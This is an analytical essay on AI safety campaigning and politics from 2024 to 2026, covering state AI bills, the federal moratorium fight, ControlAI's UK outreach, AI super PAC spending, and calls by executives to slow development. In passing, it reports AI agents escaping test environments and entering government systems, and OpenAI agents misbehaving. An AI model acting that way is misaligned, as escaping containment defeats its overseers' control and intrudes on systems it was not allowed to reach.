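The field's first big legislative campaign was for SB 1047, a California bill written by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The Center for AI Safety's Action Fund and Encode were among its official sponsors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave an amended version tentative support. Both houses passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it over concerns that it was too broad and would stifle innovation.

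A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It makes frontier companies publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It doesn't require outside audits or the ability to shut a model down. The same groups had campaigned for SB 53, and the defeated bill may have helped by making it look moderate, which would fit Elmore's argument about radical demands. But Newsom might have signed a transparency law in 2024 if the legislature had sent him one. By 2025 the leading companies already published their own safety policies, so the law required little new from them, and Anthropic endorsed it.

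New York's RAISE Act was also weakened before it became law. The legislature passed it in June 2025. That December, Transformer reported that Governor Kathy Hochul had gutted the bill and was trying to turn it into a version of California's SB 53, and she signed a weaker version later that month. Because Hochul could copy California's law, New York's is weaker evidence of campaigners' strength than a second law would normally be.

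These campaigns may also have created a well-funded opponent. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that investors probably would not have started the Leading the Future committees if Anthropic had not backed state laws. He speaks for the industry, but the timing is consistent with his account. The committees launched with more than $100 million in August 2025, while both bills were awaiting a decision.

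### The vote to keep state AI laws

Neither law would have had much effect if Congress had blocked state regulation of AI, as it nearly did in mid-2025. Republicans had put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* describes how the moratorium collapsed over a few days.

Republican governors and state senators spoke out against the moratorium. On Sunday 29 June, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt rules on child safety and the use of artists' likenesses. Late that night, the legal research group LawAI published an analysis suggesting that the exemptions might not work. Advocacy groups took it to Senate leaders the next day. Steve Bannon and the conservative lawyer Mike Davis reportedly phoned Blackburn's office, and Davis said he had urged President Trump not to endorse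 the deal.

Blackburn withdrew from the deal late on Monday. Cruz saw that he was losing and backed the amendment to remove the moratorium. The amendment passed 99 to 1. That margin makes the victory look easier than it was, because the vote might have been close if Blackburn had kept to the deal.

Transformer gives Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and LawAI much of the credit for changing Blackburn's mind. But she had been willing to accept the moratorium as long as it exempted laws protecting children and artists, and many of the groups that opposed it cared mainly about such issues. The writer thought a moratorium only on laws against extreme risks, like SB 1047, would probably have passed. If so, safety groups supplied good lawyers and organizers to a coalition whose political strength came from other issues. Pause protests played no visible part in the outcome.

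The result allowed Newsom to sign SB 53 three months later, but it did not settle the issue. The White House later pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

### What ControlAI's supporters have done

ControlAI's role is easier to isolate in Britain. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that 125 parliamentarians had signed the group's statement by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, almost all arranged by writing to people the group did not know. Of the signatories, 32 sat in devolved legislatures and 93 in Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, so about 46 were MPs, or 7% of the House of Commons.

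If every meeting was with a different person, more than three-quarters of the people ControlAI met later signed. Politicians who accept a meeting about extinction are probably more open to the subject than most, so the rate would probably be lower among the other 600 MPs.

The statement was also fairly easy to sign. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* warns that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security and asks the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems, but it doesn't mention a ban. In September 2026, ControlAI published a letter calling for a ban, and more than 70 MPs and peers signed it, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the signatories also wanted Prime Minister Andy Burnham to use Britain's presidency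 of the G20 to seek an international agreement.

So far, the support has produced these results:

- two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026
- a cross-party amendment in the House of Commons in March
- a bill to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September.

ControlAI drafted the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, so Sobel almost certainly would not have introduced it without the group. Private member's bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time, and the government rejected this one within a week. More than 150 briefings, including one for the Prime Minister's office, have put superintelligence on Parliament's agenda without changing any law. *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* (Clarke, 2025) reports that supporters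 worried that pressure from industry and the United States was making ministers too cautious. ControlAI can't remove that pressure by persuading more backbenchers unless it wins over enough of them to threaten the government's majority.

Parliament might have taken an interest even without ControlAI. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the government's lack of legal powers to examine models and stop dangerous work. The committee cited recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped test environments and entered government systems, and these may be enough to explain its report. But ControlAI had collected its first 100 signatures by December 2025, before the incidents took place.

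American lawmakers have also proposed a ban, as *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on the day Sobel introduced his bill.

### Money in the 2026 elections

The campaigns for office in 2026 involved far more money than any pause group has had. Most of it went through super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give money to candidates or coordinate with them.

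The political committee Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single federal law that overrides state rules. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave another $25 million, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). Anthropic doubled its original $20 million gift to Public First, which wants binding rules for frontier companies. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, a third set of committees backed by tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors, attacked candidates whom they associated with the AI industry.

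The industry's opponents outspent it, although it had seemed likely to spend the most. Gage puts the totals at $27.9 million for the industry's side and $44.4 million for the other two groups combined. Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million unspent.

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* puts Public First's support for him at roughly $13 million, while Rogelberg estimates that all the safety committees together provided $19 million. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote.

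The industry had little reason to celebrate, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech, he told both AI companies that he would not take direction from them.

Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits until Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. But Bores's own supporters were spending even more to promote him, so their advertisements could have caused his rise. Lasher also had $10 million from former mayor Michael Bloomberg and the backing of the retiring congressman, and people had expected him to win. The result is therefore poor evidence that either side's AI spending is effective.

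Kovacevich thinks the committees were also trying to influence other politicians, who might regulate AI more or less boldly after seeing what happened to Bores. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that by October the industry's committees were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties, and Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### The November midterms

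Democrats won large majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, calls AI a newly prominent issue. The firm expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. It says candidates talked about job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. They mentioned extinction much less, though one advertisement in Montana showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning about it.

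Hashim (2026) argues in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not decide most people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a New York Times/Siena poll in which fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue. In NBC's exit poll, however, 56% said AI and data centres were a major or crucial factor in their vote. These results can both be true because a voter can have several major factors, and the exit poll asked specifically about AI and data centres.

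Campaign professionals evidently thought the issue worked with voters. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democrats or their allies ran advertisements about holding technology companies to account. It found only two advertisements from 2020 to 2024 that mentioned Big Tech. Tech Oversight campaigns against large technology companies, but it reasonably points out that campaigns test messages before spending heavily on them. The increase is good evidence of what consultants believed, but weaker evidence of how many votes the advertisements changed.

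Gage gives the committees' results in November:

| Committees | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | One light federal law | Its Republicans lost all three competitive races; a Democrat it backed won in Florida, and it won safe seats |
| Public First | Binding rules for frontier companies | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Make AI industry money a liability | All ten of their targets lost, nine of them Republicans |

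The committees in the last row are usually credited with 11 defeats out of 11, but both targeted Jon Husted of Ohio, so that total may count him twice. Gage warns that the effect of their money is hard to separate from that of a year in which Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. A candidate's party predicts these results better than the source of the money does. In Florida's 25th district, the Democrat, supported by the industry's committees, beat the Republican, supported by Public First. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, to Congress, but he was a Democrat running in San Francisco.

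The new majority may matter more than the reasons people voted for it. Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong law early in 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval for the most powerful models. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and he thinks the Democrats might have 56, so they would need only four Republicans. If the president vetoed the bill, an override would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 29 in the House.

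Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect such a varied group of Democrats to disagree about what to pass. Many new members have promised to do something about AI without saying what, which gives an opening to safety groups and to anyone else with a draft bill.

### Google DeepMind and its promises

PauseAI's 2025 campaign against Google DeepMind demanded that the company keep promises it had made. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other developers had promised to test their models for severe risks and be open about the results. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a system card, the document in which a company describes a model's abilities and safety tests. Within days, Transformer accused Google of breaking its promises. Google published a short report some weeks later.

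PauseAI protested at the company's London office that summer, and the MP Iqbal Mohamed joined. The open letter signed by 63 politicians followed in August. Google published a safety report alongside the release of Gemini 3 in November and said that Britain's AI Security Institute had received early access.

This is close to what the campaigners had asked for, but journalists had complained first, and the EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models had taken effect in August. The first report on Gemini 2.5 Pro also came out before the protest. PauseAI probably made the omission more embarrassing and a repeat somewhat less likely. That would still be a good use of a few months of volunteers' time. The campaign also had the advantage that anyone could check whether Google had complied.

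### The 2026 calls to slow down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces better ones. The letter was addressed to a government, so a company could agree with it without changing what it was doing, whereas the Google employees who opposed Project Maven had used their bargaining power against their own employer.

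In September Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported him. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* that the leaders of all the major AI companies wanted slower development and urgent federal legislation. Trump replied that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and that it pleased only China.

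Amodei gave more detail in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wanted mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and government power to block dangerous training. He also suggested that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause.

The order of events suggests that the chief executives said this mainly because of what was happening inside their companies, although pause campaigners had wanted them to say something like it for three years. Anthropic reported in September that AI now led more than a quarter of its research and development work. The evaluator METR later estimated that the pace of improvement at Anthropic had doubled within a year, largely because AI was speeding up the work. OpenAI's agents had misbehaved repeatedly that spring. The employees' letter came next, then Jacob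 Coxon's resignation and the executives' statements.

Public mobilization surged afterwards. PauseAI's wave of sign-ups came during the September news, and the national walkout and the largest London march followed. The public had also been worried about AI since at least 2023, and that worry had hardly changed, so it can't easily explain why executives changed their position in one particular month.

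Public pressure may still have affected what executives said and how openly they said it. Calling for a slowdown was riskier for an executive in 2022 than it is now that voters are angry about data centres and candidates are running advertisements against technology companies. Campaigners had also made the idea of a conditional pause familiar. Hassabis had supported a pause in principle by February, well before the September news.

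Commercial motives may also have played a part. A slowdown that applies to every company lets the leading ones keep their lead, and a federal law could replace stricter state laws. Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out that Anthropic was warning of catastrophe while preparing to sell shares to the public. But warning that its product might kill people is unlikely to attract investors, so commercial motives seem unlikely to be the whole explanation.

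The calls also did not commit anyone to slowing down alone. Hashim and colleagues reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was glad Amodei had proposed pacing but complained that he seemed to be waiting for others. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, wanted Anthropic or OpenAI to stop first, even though he thought one company's pause could not last long. If the subpoenas that WilmerHale expects produce the companies' internal messages from the summer of 2026, those messages may show whether executives were more worried about their models or about voters.

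### The nuclear freeze

People who hope a mass movement can still restrain AI often compare such a movement to the nuclear freeze campaign. *Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026) traces that campaign to Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student who in 1980 wrote a four-page call for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. She thought earlier campaigns had failed to attract most people because they opposed single weapons with technical arguments or asked one side to disarm alone. A halt by both sides was easy to understand and harder to call surrender.

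Activists first put a nuclear freeze to voters in 1980, in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts. It won 59% of the vote on the same day that Ronald Reagan carried those districts. Voters approved it almost everywhere in later ballots, which covered about a third of the American electorate. A million people marched to Central Park just over two years after Forsberg published her call for the freeze. Supporters included labour unions, retired admirals and, perhaps most importantly, Catholic bishops and other religious groups.

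The House of Representatives passed a non-binding nuclear freeze resolution in 1983. The next year, Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it. Yet in 1987 Reagan signed a missile treaty that went further than a freeze would have for the weapons it covered.

Historians disagree about why the Reagan administration negotiated with the Soviet Union over nuclear weapons. Lawrence Wittner gives the protesters much of the credit, arguing that they made its early talk of winning a nuclear war politically impossible and pushed the administration into negotiations. Paul Lettow emphasizes Reagan himself, who had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons long before the marches. Others point to Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985 and wanted to spend less on the arms race. These explanations are compatible, because protest could have made Reagan more willing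 to negotiate and he would still have needed a Soviet leader who would agree to a deal.

PauseAI has copied the most useful part of Forsberg's idea by asking for a halt that binds every country. But more than three years after PauseAI began, its largest march had drawn only about a thousandth as many people as Forsberg's movement drew to Central Park.

The closest parallel to the nuclear freeze ballots is the opposition to data centres. In November 2026 voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states, almost half of them in Ohio. These votes have more direct force than the freeze ballots, which were only advisory and did not stop any missiles. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning after the election that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. Such moratoria might slow AI more than anything the pause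 groups have done, although the voters were mostly thinking about their own towns.

Local votes against data centres also restrain only one side. Developers can build in another state or country, and a town in Ohio can't negotiate with China. Forsberg's supporters also voted locally, but for an agreement with Moscow that would have restrained both countries.
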